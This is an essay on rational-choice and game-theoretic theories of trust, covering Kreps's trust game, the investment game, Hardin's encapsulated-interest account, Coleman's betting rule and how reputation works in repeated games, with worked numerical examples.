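# Rational-choice and game-theoretic models of trust and their limits for judging trustworthy agents

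## Trust, reliance and the trust game

Trust is the attitude of someone who depends on another party and expects that party to act as needed. A patient trusts a surgeon and a lender trusts a borrower, though neither the patient nor the lender can simply force the result. Philosophers and social scientists agree that nearly every kind of cooperation needs trust, but disagree about what trust is. One group of accounts comes from rational-choice theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, given what they want and believe. On these accounts, to trust someone is to estimate how that person will act. Game theory, the branch of rational-choice theory for situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do, then provides a way to work out when acting on the estimate is worthwhile. Critics answer that such an estimate captures a person's reliability but leaves out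 whatever makes the person worthy of trust. Most of the argument concerns trust between people, which philosophers generally take as the model for other kinds, but some philosophers now ask whether the same concepts apply to robots.

### Trust and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude of the trustor, the party who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of the trustee, the party on whom the trustor depends. Either can occur without the other. The victim of a fraud trusts someone who is not trustworthy, and an honest newcomer to a village may be trustworthy for years before anybody there trusts him. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes justified trust, for which the trustor has good evidence, from well-grounded trust, in which the trustee really is trustworthy. Someone who carefully checks a skilled impostor's references and believes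 them has justified trust that is not well-grounded.

Acting on trust is different from trusting, because it is a choice. A shopkeeper can trust a new cashier completely and still lock the safe at night because the insurance policy requires it. Another may distrust the cashier but leave him alone with the till because nobody else is available to mind it. An onlooker who judged by behaviour alone would get both attitudes wrong. Researchers who run trust experiments have the same problem, because they see choices and have to infer the attitudes behind them.

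People also usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The political theorist Russell Hardin, who explains trust by the trustee's own reasons for taking the trustor's interests into account, wrote that "trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants during a holiday but not to look after your daughter. Specifying X shows that trust concerns competence as well as willingness, since the neighbour may love your daughter but not know what to do when she runs a fever.

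Trust also has a two-place form, in which A trusts B with no task in mind. Most philosophers think it derives from many cases of trusting B to do particular things. Some disagree, including Paul Faulkner, who gives the example of a baby that trusts its mother without any thought of what it trusts her to do. The models that follow all use the three-place form. They fix one task, such as returning some money, so they are little help in understanding what it is to trust a person in general.

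Reliance is broader than trust. Richard Holton explained in a 1994 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that to rely on something happening I need only plan on its happening and "work around the supposition that it will". I don't have to be certain of it. A commuter who arranges a meeting for nine is relying on the 8.15 train even if she has doubts about it. Reliance also requires no goodwill from the person who relies. Faulkner (2017) observes in *The Problem of Trust* that circumstances can force us to rely, whereas a person who trusts is willing to rely and is optimistic about the other's motives.

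Suppose a traveller has to wake at five for a flight. She sets an alarm clock, and a friend also promises to telephone. She relies on both in Holton's sense, because she goes to sleep supposing that one or the other will wake her. If both fail, she may be annoyed with the clock, but it has not wronged her. She may feel let down by her friend, ask for an explanation and expect an apology. The philosopher Annette Baier made this difference central in 1986, writing that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Many philosophers have followed her in thinking that trust is reliance plus something extra, but they disagree about whether that is an expectation of goodwill, a commitment on the trustee's side, or something else.

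One can rely on a person without trusting him, so the distinction between trust and reliance is not simply one between people and things. Following Hardin, Faulkner illustrates this with Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could rely on him as they would on a clock. Kant did not walk for the neighbours' sake, and they did not suppose that he did, so they would have had no complaint against him if he had stayed in bed one morning.

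The test of betrayal also has difficult cases, such as what philosophers call therapeutic trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting the teenager to misuse it, in the hope that the gesture will encourage more responsible behaviour later. If the car comes back dented, the parents may be disappointed rather than betrayed, because they half expected it. The example also poses a difficulty for the view that trust is a favourable estimate of how someone will behave, since these parents lend the car without one.

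### A trust game in numbers

Game theorists set all of this aside at first and look only at the choice. A game consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where a choice might arise, including points that play never reaches. A payoff is a number that represents how a player evaluates an outcome. Money is often a convenient example, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes clear that an outcome can equally include winning or feeling guilt. The same article distinguishes a game from a gamble, such as a bet on the weather, where the bettor can take the odds as given. A player in a game has to work out how another reasoning player is likely to respond, based on that player's payoffs.

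The economist David Kreps introduced the simplest game of trust in 1990. A wholesaler has stock that cost 10, and a travelling trader offers to sell it. If the wholesaler declines, neither gains or loses anything. If he hands the stock over, the trader can either work through the season, sell everything for 25, bring back 15 and keep 10, or sell it all quickly for 15 and disappear. The possible outcomes are listed below as gains and losses from the starting point, with the payoff of the trustor (the wholesaler) first.

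| What happens | Payoffs (trustor, trustee) |
|---|---|
| The trustor does not trust | (0, 0) |
| The trustor trusts and the trustee honours the trust | (5, 10) |
| The trustor trusts and the trustee exploits the trust | (-10, 15) |

Game theorists use backward induction to work out what rational players will do. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes the steps: determine the best choice at the last move, take that choice as given, and step back to the move before. Here the trader moves last. Once the stock is on the cart, honouring the trust brings the trader 10 and exploiting it brings 15, so a trader who cares only about these payoffs exploits it. The wholesaler can follow the same reasoning, so he expects trusting to bring him -10 rather than the 5 he would earn if the trader honoured the trust. Refusing brings him 0, so he refuses, and the game ends at (0, 0).

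The result is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the trader plans to exploit trust, the wholesaler loses by switching to trust. If the wholesaler refuses, the trader gets 0 whatever she planned. The attractive combination, in which he trusts and she honours the trust, is not an equilibrium, because she could get 15 instead of 10 by exploiting him.

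Both players end up with (0, 0), though each would prefer (5, 10). Because the wholesaler foresees that the trader would cheat, her freedom to do so leaves her 10 worse off than if she could commit herself to honesty. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, describes Kreps's game as a one-sided variation of the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the trust game, only the trustee has this temptation to defect. The wholesaler would gladly deal with an honest trader and refuses only to protect himself.

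The argument does not depend on the exact figures. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, write the game with letters in place of numbers and note that a self-interested trustee will betray the trustor whenever betrayal gives the trustee a higher payoff than reciprocity, however small the difference. The trustor will then keep the status quo, provided that betrayal would leave the trustor worse off than not trusting. The argument does assume that the parties meet only once, that no court or contract enforces the promise, and that the trustor knows how the trustee ranks the outcomes.

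The trustee's payoffs represent how strongly she leans towards honouring the trust, but not her reasons for doing so. Suppose the trader would feel guilty enough about running off to take 6 from the value of the 15. Exploiting is now worth 9 to her and honouring is still worth 10, so she comes back with the money, and a wholesaler who knows this about her hands over the stock. Game theory therefore does not require people to be selfish. But if she felt no guilt and instead faced a certain fine of 6, exploiting would again be worth 9 and the reasoning would be the same.

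### The investment game

In the binary game the trustor can only trust or refuse. Laboratory researchers mostly use the investment game from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), which lets the trustor choose how much to trust. In the rules given in *Investment Game*, from the economics teaching site EconPort, two players who do not know each other's identity each start with $10. The trustor sends the trustee all, some or none of the $10, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee sees the amount and decides how much, if any, to give back, which ends the game.

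If the trustor sends *s* dollars and the trustee returns *r*, the trustor ends with 10 - *s* + *r* and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* - *r*. If the trustor sends all $10, the trustor has nothing and the trustee has $40 before any money is returned. If the trustee then returns $15, the trustor ends with $15 and the trustee with $25, so both have gained. Any return between $10 and $30 leaves neither player worse off than at the start. Whatever amount the trustor sends, they break even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum.

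Backward induction gives the same result as before. The trustee loses every dollar they return and gains nothing in exchange, so a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing. Each ends with $10, although full investment would have given them $40 to divide instead of $20. Other versions use different sums but follow the same logic. In the version Faulkner describes, only the trustor starts with money, £100, and the experimenter multiplies the transfer by four.

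Berg and her co-authors designed their experiment to exclude explanations other than trust. According to EconPort's summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, the players played once, under a double-blind procedure that hid each subject's decisions. They could not build a reputation, enforce a contract or punish a trustee who kept everything. Most trustors still sent money, which is largely why the game has remained in use for so long. *The Trust-Building Game*, a paper from December 2025, still describes it as a foundational framework for analyzing trust, which researchers use to quantify people's willingness to trust and to evaluate trustworthiness.

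Philosophers have begun to question whether the investment game measures trust and trustworthiness, since players may have other reasons to hand over money. A trustor may send $5 out of generosity, expecting none of it back. A trustee may return $7 to repay a kindness, or because she dislikes ending up so much richer than the other player. Jason D'Cruz argues in *What Does the Trust Game Measure?* (2025) that the trustee's motive in the classic game is indeterminate, so researchers are not entitled to read the return of money as a sign of trustworthiness.

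### Is a correct forecast enough?

Whether D'Cruz's objection succeeds depends on what trustworthiness is. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low, and they are trustworthy if they are willing to do what we trust them to do, whether out of loyalty, fear of a fine or any other motive. On such a view, it matters little if the trustee's motive in the investment game is obscure, so long as the trustee would return the money. Opponents reply that this is an account of reliability, the tendency to behave as others rely on one to behave, and that trustworthiness requires something more.

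According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone and believing that they will come through. Affective trust involves expecting that the trustee ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason. Faulkner thinks only affective trust can be betrayed. The wholesaler who works out from the payoffs that the trader will return has predictive trust, but the calculation doesn't give him affective trust.

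Someone who holds a risk-assessment view of trust can take a close interest in motives, because motives are evidence about conduct. A trader who stays honest because she fears the court will need watching once the court closes. A wholesaler who knows her motive will predict her behaviour better than one who knows only her past returns. So an example in which a bad motive eventually leads to bad behaviour is not evidence against the risk-assessment view.

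Holding the forecast fixed shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose two traders are both certain to bring the money back in every situation the wholesaler will ever meet, one because she thinks she owes it to him and the other because she is afraid of being caught. If judging trustworthiness requires only a correct forecast of the trustee's conduct, the two traders are equally trustworthy and the wholesaler has nothing left to learn. Philosophers who think that the motive matters would say that he knows everything the frightened trader will do but still has not shown her to be trustworthy.

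## Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest

A third trader, like the other two, is certain to bring the money back. She wants to sell the wholesaler's stock again next season, and she knows that he will not deal with her again if she robs him. She has no special sense of duty and no fear of the courts. Russell Hardin thought that motives like hers lie behind most trust. On his theory, the wholesaler trusts her if he believes that she values their dealings and will look after his interests for that reason. This is a stricter condition than a risk-assessment view sets, but it is too weak for philosophers who think that trust involves goodwill or duty, since this trader may be thinking only of her own profits.

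### Trust as a belief

For Hardin, trusting someone means believing that the person is trustworthy in some matter, and people cannot choose their beliefs. A woman who thinks her brother will gamble away a loan can't believe otherwise just because he begs her to. She can still lend him the money, but she would be taking a risk without trusting him.

Hardin can therefore reply that the parents who lend their teenager the car do not trust him but have a good reason to act as if they did.

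Other theorists treat trust as the decision itself. According to the sociologist Karen Cook's summary in *Trust in Society* (2001), David Messick and Roderick Kramer think people decide to trust by judging whether the other person will follow ordinary ethical rules, such as keeping promises. Urging people to trust one another more makes sense on this view, but on Hardin's it is useless without evidence that the others deserve trust.

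### The trustee's own reason

Hardin called his condition for trust encapsulated interest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the digital-records project InterPARES Trust, he writes that I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and therefore have a self-interested reason to take my interests into account. I expect us to go on dealing with each other, and I think that you want this and would put it at risk by neglecting me. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, adds that I can trust you without believing that you will never let me down, as long as I think you have a strong interest in not doing so.

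On Hardin's account, trust requires more than interests that happen to coincide. A passenger expects a taxi driver to avoid a crash, but he would be just as careful with an empty car. Suppose instead that her flight lands two hours late and her regular driver is still waiting at the airport because he wants to keep her as a customer. He has taken her interests into account, and if she expected him to, she trusted him. Kant's neighbours had only the first kind of expectation. Hardin also said he had great confidence that the sun would rise each day but did not, in any meaningful sense, trust it to rise, a remark that InterPARES Trust also records. Similarly, a person could have confidence in a machine that had no interests of its own, but not trust it in Hardin's sense.

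People may encapsulate someone's interests for reasons other than wanting to keep the relationship going. A parent or close friend may value the trustor's welfare for its own sake, and Cook includes such cases in Hardin's definition. A trader who will never see a wholesaler again may still treat him well because other wholesalers, whose business she needs, will hear about it.

In *Internet Capital*, Hardin accepts that trust may also rest on the trustee's moral commitments or character, but he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common than either. He points out that when you trust a man whom I distrust, we may both be right if his trustworthiness depends on his interests, because he may need your business but not mine. If it depended on his character or moral commitments, one of us would have to be wrong about him.

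Some readers have found this account too cold. Woodruff (2008), in *Book review*, quotes a definition by Cook, Hardin and the political scientist Margaret Levi, in which the trustor believes that the other party has an incentive "to take his or her interests to heart". Woodruff doubts that incentives can make anyone do this. Incentives can make someone careful, but critics doubt that they can also make someone trustworthy. They cite a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well for a demeaning reason of his own.

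### Coercion, law and the endgame

In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2004) discusses an objection by the philosopher Lawrence Becker to theories that treat trust as a belief about someone's incentives. Becker objected that such theories reduce trust to knowledge of a person combined with power over that person. Farrell replies with an example of Hardin's. If I hold a gun to your head, I know that you have an overwhelming interest in obeying me, but it would make no sense to say that I trust you. Hardin explains that trust involves risk, and I face almost none while I hold the gun.

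The explanation oddly implies that I don't trust a completely trustworthy friend, since she leaves me almost no risk either. The definition of encapsulated interest provides a better explanation, which is that the man at gunpoint does not value our relationship. He wants it to end as soon as possible, and he will stop serving my interests when I put the gun away.

Law can also make trust unnecessary, as the history of marriage illustrates. Where divorce is practically impossible and the courts punish desertion, a wife can rely on the courts to make her husband stay and support her, even if he despises her. Where either spouse can leave easily, he stays only as long as he has his own reasons to, so her confidence has to rest on what she believes about him. Easy divorce makes her more vulnerable, but it also gives her better evidence about him, because if he stays, it isn't because the law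 forces him to.

Law does not always crowd out trust. Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in the introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009) that reliable state institutions let people begin relationships at fairly low risk while they learn about each other. For example, a landlord who holds a deposit can let a flat to a stranger, and after three years of punctual rent she may have grounds to trust the tenant with more than the deposit would cover.

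The trustee's reason for behaving well comes from future dealings, so it weakens as the end of those dealings approaches, which is known as the endgame effect. A trader on her last journey before retirement gets 10 by returning with the money and 15 by running off, and she has no future trade to lose. A husband who has secretly decided to leave has less reason than before to be careful with the joint account.

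A sudden rise in the stakes has the same effect. Suppose the trader values all her future seasons with the wholesaler at 40. That is more than the extra 5 she could make by cheating him over an ordinary load, but less than the extra 50 from a load ten times as large. Game theorists have worked out exact conditions of this kind for repeated games. Hardin asks who you would sell your house to on a legally unenforceable contract for large monthly payments over twenty years. At $1,000 a month, the buyer would owe $240,000 on the day he moved in, and few people would pay that much to keep an acquaintance.

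Hardin concluded that trust can support only part of social life. Following David Hume, he observed that a very small society can keep order without a government because everyone watches everyone else. In a large society, people can have ongoing relationships with only a small fraction of those they depend on, and even friends cannot safely make very large exchanges on trust alone. Where trust is not enough, people need a government that enforces contracts.

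### Street-level epistemology

On this theory, trust depends on what the trustor knows about the trustee's reasons, and most people don't know much about them. *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (Hardin 1992) criticizes rational-choice theorists and others who start from an objective assessment of the risks and benefits of trusting. Real people have to judge from whatever knowledge they have. Some of it comes from long and close relationships, but Hardin denied that they are the only source.

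Distrust can therefore be both reasonable and mistaken. Suppose eight out of ten traders in a region are honest. A wholesaler who hands over his stock gains 5 if the trader is honest and loses 10 if not, so he makes 2 on average. A newcomer who does not know these odds tries three traders and two rob him, which happens to about one newcomer in ten. From what he has seen, a trader is more likely to rob him than not, so he gives up and has no further dealings that could correct his estimate. His neighbour, who met three honest traders, carries on and will soon find out if she has been too optimistic. So experience corrects excessive trust more readily than excessive distrust. Hardin noted that people with bad early experience may trust less later and lose opportunities for mutual gain.

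The newcomer is also a hard case for a rule that many philosophers would find natural. The philosophy book chapter *The Value of Trust* argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that you trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. The newcomer follows his evidence but ends up distrusting traders who are mostly honest.

Some experimental work fits Hardin's account. Cook reports that the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his collaborators found that people who trust others readily are better than distrustful people at telling which partners will cooperate and which will defect. Distrustful people may get less practice because they avoid risky dealings with strangers. But they could also avoid strangers because they are bad at judging them, which would be prudent.

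### Why trustworthiness is the social good

Despite the newcomer's losses, Hardin thought the emphasis should be on making people more trustworthy rather than on getting them to trust more. A society generally gains when its members become more trustworthy, but it gains from more trust only if the people trusted deserve it, because fraudsters do best among people who trust freely. Cook therefore reads much of the public worry about declining trust as worry about a lack of trustworthiness. If doctors have become less trustworthy, lower trust in them is the correct response, and a campaign to restore it would expose patients to harm.

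Hardin thought distrust could be useful in politics. In *Liberal distrust* (2002), he traced the beginnings of both economic and political liberalism to distrust of government, and argued that the main purpose of the American constitution was to restrict what government could do.

Hardin's definition also casts doubt on generalized trust, a favourable attitude to people in general, including strangers. Surveys measure it by asking people whether, as a general rule, they can trust others in their society. Political scientists such as Ronald Inglehart have used the answers to explain why some democracies do better than others. But a stranger has no relationship with me to preserve, and I usually know nothing about his reputation. Someone who answers yes is therefore making an optimistic guess rather than reporting trust in Hardin's sense. Farrell, in *The Political Economy of Trust* (2009),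 adds that trust and distrust usually involve specific people and matters, so questions about people in general are unlikely to reveal much about how anyone acts.

Optimistic guesses still matter, even in Hardin's theory. The newcomer needs one to try his first trader, and how long he persists after a loss depends on how optimistic he was at the start. The surveys may therefore be measuring something important, even if it is optimism rather than trust.

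### A concept for explaining cooperation

Hardin also had a methodological reason for defining trust as he did. In a 2006 book, he held that a theory of trust should show how trust arises from people's central concerns and help explain their behaviour and institutions. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, uses this requirement to argue against philosophers who count reliance as trust only when it rests on special attitudes, such as optimism about the other person's goodwill.

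Nickel's main example is the arrival of the seventeenth-century French explorer La Salle at an Illinois settlement. The French landed holding guns, and some Illinois warriors aimed arrows at them. Two chiefs then held out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe signifying peace, and La Salle displayed one in return. Soon the Illinois were feeding their visitors by hand. Neither side had much reason to believe in the other's goodwill. If their reliance on each other was therefore not trust, trust cannot explain whatever cooperation grew out of the meeting. If it was trust of the demanding kind, both sides must have held attitudes that the historical account does not describe and the circumstances did not justify. Nickel finds both answers unattractive. Such reliance can grow into regular cooperation, or fail and lead people to adopt safeguards such as treaties, whether or not anyone is optimistic about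 goodwill.

Nickel does not conclude that every special condition on trust must go. He thinks one view that includes such a condition does well by Hardin's standard. On this view, the trustor expects the trustee to notice that someone is relying on him and to become more reliable as a result. When Britta lists Leif as a referee on a job application, she expects her dependence on him to give him a reason to recommend her. She would not expect this of an office where a supervisor takes over whenever a clerk fails to do the work, and Nickel would call her attitude to the office confidence. But the view does well by Hardin's standard only if it allows Leif to have strategic reasons, such as fear of sanctions or concern for his reputation. Faulkner, who defends a version of the view, resists this because he thinks a trustworthy person must act because the other person depends on him.

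Another of Nickel's examples challenges Hardin's own account. Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80 and may share with her. She expects him to share because she thinks he regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. She therefore believes that he wants to preserve the relationship and has his own reason to share, which is very nearly what Hardin's definition of trust requires. But most philosophers would deny that she trusts him. Hardin could accept that she does, or he could say more about what valuing a relationship involves.

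Nickel does not think that explanatory usefulness settles what trust is. Doctors may have the authority to define arthritis, but no single discipline has that authority over trust, which is a public concept like democracy. He is equally cautious about the opposing intuitions. Dutch speakers can naturally use one word, *betrouwbaarheid*, for both reliability and trustworthiness, so the sharp distinction that English-speaking philosophers draw between the two may not be obvious to everyone.

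### Power and institutions

Farrell's studies of small manufacturers show what Hardin's theory can explain. He compared packaging-machine makers around Bologna with machine-tool makers around Stuttgart. Firms in districts like these cooperate so closely that some scholars thought rational-choice theory could not account for the trust between them. In *Trust and Political Economy*, Farrell (2005) found evidence that this trust depends on institutions, the rules under which the firms operate. We would expect this if owners trust their partners because they understand what those partners stand to gain or lose. But two cases are a narrow basis for a general theory, and Farrell himself calls such studies an imperfect test.

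Farrell and Knight (2003), in *Trust, Institutions and Institutional Evolution*, argue that changes in power within such districts also affect trust, and encapsulated interest suggests how. Suppose a manufacturer buys gearboxes from one of only two workshops in the area. He and the workshop's owner need each other about equally, so each has a reason to consider the other's interests. If a dozen more workshops open, he can replace her within a week and has much less reason to care whether she prospers. She understands this, so she has less reason to trust him, even though his character hasn't changed and his new power may make her more obedient.

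Incentives can also explain so much that trust has nothing left to explain. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that cooperation in business follows from the parties' interests and that theories of trust add little. Farrell sees a related problem in game-theoretic models where institutions leave nobody with an incentive to cheat. If the rules explain everything, it is hard to say what trust contributes. Farrell (2009), in *A Theory of Institutions and Trust*, finds the opposite fault in the best theories of trust, which stress personal relationships and have little room for institutions.

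He proposes adding informal rules to Hardin's theory. Communities often have a shared understanding of whom one may trust and in what circumstances, and their members apply it to people they barely know. Field experiments that James Habyarimana and colleagues ran in Kampala, summarized in *Whom Can We Trust?*, support him. The researchers found that people cooperated more within their own ethnic group because its members enforced norms of cooperation on one another, so each had a reason to cooperate that the others could count on. Neither a preference for helping similar people nor a belief in their competence explained the difference.

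The same kind of reasoning can also spread distrust. Farrell compares his manufacturers with the Sicilian Mafia, whose members also judge one another by their interests and by what they hear from others. The manufacturers are deciding which subcontractors they can trust, whereas a mafioso has to judge whether a friend who invites him to a secluded spot intends to strangle him.

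## When trusting pays and when honouring trust pays

In the game between the wholesaler and the travelling trader, the wholesaler knew the trader's payoffs, so he could be certain that she would run off with his stock. Most trustors know much less about the people they deal with. Like Farrell's manufacturers and mafiosi, they have to decide how likely another person must be to behave well before it is worth dealing with him. The sociologist James Coleman gave an exact rule for this in the early 1980s.

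### Coleman's rule

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, Coleman argued that a potential trustor faces the same decision as someone placing a bet. The decision depends on the gain *G* if the trustee proves trustworthy, the loss *L* if not, and the probability *p* of the gain. Trusting brings *pG* - (1 - *p*)*L* on average, and refusing brings nothing. A trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk should therefore trust when *p*/(1 - *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*.

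The wholesaler gains 5 if the trader comes back and loses 10 if she doesn't, so *L*/*G* is 2. He should hand over his stock only if she is more than twice as likely to return as to disappear, so *p* must be above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 3.33, and he has no reason to prefer either choice.

Coleman takes one of his examples from a book about merchant bankers. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a bank in London. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the Hambros manager had arranged the payment by telex, without a signed contract. He knew Hambros could lose £200,000, but the potential gain, the shipowner's future business, was much harder to value. If he put it at £10,000, he needed odds of better than 20 to 1,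 or a probability above 95 per cent, that the shipowner would repay.

Coleman used the rule to explain why trustors look for information. They want to move their estimate of *p* well above or below the critical value, so they can be confident of their choice. Sometimes a third party can give them that confidence. The Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard knew little about the shipowner, but it trusted Hambros, which would have to repay the money if he defaulted. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler breaks down with rain on the way. A neighbour persuades a second farmer, who has never met the first, to bale the hay for the price of the fuel. Unlike Hambros, the neighbour guarantees nothing, and would lose only some of his standing as a judge of people if the first farmer never returned the favour.

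### Trust as a probability

Coleman treated trust as an action, whereas the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined it in 1988 as the estimate behind the action. In his definition, quoted in Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, trust is "a particular level of a subjective probability" that another agent will perform some action. The person trusting makes this estimate before he can monitor the action, and the action affects what he himself should do. Gambetta added that when we call someone trustworthy, we mean that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him, and that an untrustworthy person's is too low.

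This has an odd consequence when the stakes change. Suppose the wholesaler thinks the trader has a 75 per cent chance of returning, which is enough for him to risk stock that cost 10. If the same deal put 20 at risk for the same gain of 5, he would need a probability above 80 per cent, so he would refuse. By Gambetta's account he should now call her untrustworthy, although he expects the same conduct as before. It seems more natural to say that she is as trustworthy as ever but the risk is now too high for him.

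The economist Partha Dasgupta avoided this difficulty by separating the two ideas. In *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), he used "trustworthiness" to mean a person's general disposition, including how much she values her own honesty. To trust her to do a particular thing, we also need to know her circumstances, because a large enough temptation can make even a trustworthy person break her word. The *p* in Coleman's rule therefore describes a person in a particular situation, so a wholesaler who has estimated it for an ordinary load should not assume it holds for a cartful of jewels.

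The computer scientist Steve Marsh wanted to represent trust in a form that computers could use. He was drawn to definitions like Gambetta's but came to doubt them. In *Can We See It?*, he objects that people in a trusting relationship do not flip a coin every morning to decide how to behave. But a subjective probability measures the trustor's uncertainty, so a wholesaler can give the trader a 75 per cent chance of returning while believing that she made up her mind long ago.

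A more serious objection, from James, is that Coleman never explained where *p* comes from. Without an explanation, James adds, the theory amounts to the obvious claim that we trust people who seem trustworthy enough. Raub (2017) gives part of the answer with a game in *Rational Models*. The wholesaler meets one of two kinds of trader at random. With probability *p* she would feel guilty about stealing, so exploiting him is worth less to her than honouring his trust. Otherwise she has the original payoffs. She knows which kind she is, but he knows only *p*. Only the first kind will return, so he should trust when *p* is above 2/3. Coleman's rule now follows from the game instead of being a separate assumption.

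That still leaves open why some share of traders feel guilty. Anderlini and Terlizzese (2017), in *Equilibrium trust*, go further by determining the level of trust within the model. Trustors who meet more cheats than they expected lower their estimates of how many people are honest until those estimates are correct. People who cheat suffer a loss of utility that depends partly on the individual and partly on society. The social part shrinks as more people cheat, so cheating might lead to more cheating.

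### Repeating the game

Coleman's rule concerns only the trustor's choice. Game theorists have worked out how likely future business must be for the trustee to act honestly.

Suppose that after each season there is a probability *w* that another will follow. The wholesaler trusts the trader in the first season and continues until she steals from him, after which he never deals with her again. If she always honours his trust, she can expect 10 now, 10*w* from the next season, 10*w*² from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 - *w*). If she steals the stock, she gets 15 now and nothing afterwards. Honouring trust is therefore at least as good as stealing when 10/(1 - *w*) is at least 15, which requires *w* to be at least 1/3.

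Raub's general condition is that honouring trust pays if the trustee's weight on the future is at least her extra gain from exploiting trust, divided by the difference between what she gets from exploiting it and what she gets when nobody trusts her. Here the minimum weight is (15 - 10)/(15 - 0) = 1/3. If she could sell the stolen stock for 60, it would rise to 50/60, or 5/6. The same arithmetic applies if another season is certain but she values later money less than money now, with *w* as the discount factor. The trader who valued her future seasons at 40, and whose interests encapsulated the wholesaler's in Hardin's sense, gave next season a weight of 0.8.

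The wholesaler's possible loss does not appear in this condition. If losing the stock would ruin him, he needs to be much surer of the trader before he trusts her, but her temptation stays the same. Coleman's rule contains none of her payoffs. The two calculations are linked only by the wholesaler's estimate of *p*, which should be high if he knows that she has enough to lose.

His threat to stop dealing with her also has to be credible, and it is. After a theft, she expects him never to trust her again, so if he did, she would have no reason not to steal again. He therefore does best to refuse. Game theorists call this equilibrium subgame-perfect because no player would gain by abandoning the plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

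A *w* above 1/3 makes honest dealing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even if another season is almost certain, there is also an equilibrium in which the wholesaler never trusts, the trader would rob him if he did, and both stay poor. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of each other, and more calculation may not help them. Furlong makes a similar point with an example from the economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap. Two drivers approaching a junction could reason endlessly about what each expects the other to expect, but both can proceed safely if they share the rule of giving way to traffic from the right.

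Raub reports Kreps's result that a series of wholesalers who each meet the trader once can deter her from stealing as effectively as one who returns every season, if every newcomer knows what she has done and refuses her after any theft. The threshold is still 1/3. But a wholesaler who has just lost his stock gains little by warning the next one, and he may prefer to keep quiet if they are competitors. Raub therefore expects reputation to work less well when sharing information takes effort or money, or when the information is unreliable.

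All of these results depend on the wholesaler and the trader not knowing which season will be the last. If everyone knows that the tenth is the last, the trader will steal in the tenth whatever has happened before. Her conduct in the ninth then can't affect the tenth, so she will steal in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so the wholesaler never trusts her.

### A reputation in two rounds

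This conclusion changes if wholesalers are unsure what kind of trader they are dealing with. Suppose each trader makes two journeys and meets a different wholesaler each time. The second wholesaler knows what happened on the first journey. Half the traders are committed, meaning they always bring the money back. The other half are uncommitted, meaning they care only about their payoffs, and they value money from the second journey as much as money from the first. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking at them.

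On the second journey an uncommitted trader gains nothing later from being honest, so she will exploit anyone who trusts her. The second wholesaler should therefore trust her only if the chance that she is committed is at least 2/3. If she stole on the first journey, he knows that she is uncommitted and refuses. If she has a clean record, he has to work out how likely an uncommitted trader is to have one too.

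The uncommitted traders can't all have honoured trust on the first journey. If they had, every trader would have a clean record, the chance of meeting a committed one would still be 1/2, and the second wholesaler would refuse. An uncommitted trader would then have earned only 10 when she could have stolen 15. They can't all have stolen either. If they had, only committed traders would have clean records, and the second wholesaler would always trust a trader who had one. An uncommitted trader could then honour trust once for 10 and steal 15 on the second journey, for a total of 25.

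In equilibrium, then, only a share *q* of the uncommitted traders honour trust on the first journey. Out of 100 traders, the 50 committed ones and 50*q* uncommitted ones finish that journey with clean records. The second wholesaler is at his threshold when 50/(50 + 50*q*) = 2/3, so *q* is one half. He then trusts a trader with a clean record one time in three. This keeps uncommitted traders indifferent, because honouring trust brings them 10 plus a one-in-three chance of another 15, which averages 15, the same as stealing at once.

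So 75 of the 100 traders honour trust on the first journey, although only 50 are committed. The first wholesaler can reasonably trust, since 75 per cent is more than 2/3, and he makes 1.25 on average. Without the second journey he would have refused, because half the traders would have robbed him. But 25 of the 75 traders with clean records would exploit the next wholesaler who trusted them, so if he assumed that traders who had been honest once would be honest again, he would be wrong about a third of them.

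The second wholesaler can't distinguish committed traders from their imitators, so he turns most of the committed traders away. They end up with 13.33 on average, less than the 15 that uncommitted traders make.

A longer record is not always more informative. If the same population makes ten journeys, every trader honours trust on the first eight, because even an uncommitted trader has too much future business to lose. The ninth wholesaler sees eight honest journeys but knows no more than the first did about who is committed. On the ninth journey half of the uncommitted traders steal, and on the tenth every uncommitted trader who still has the chance steals.

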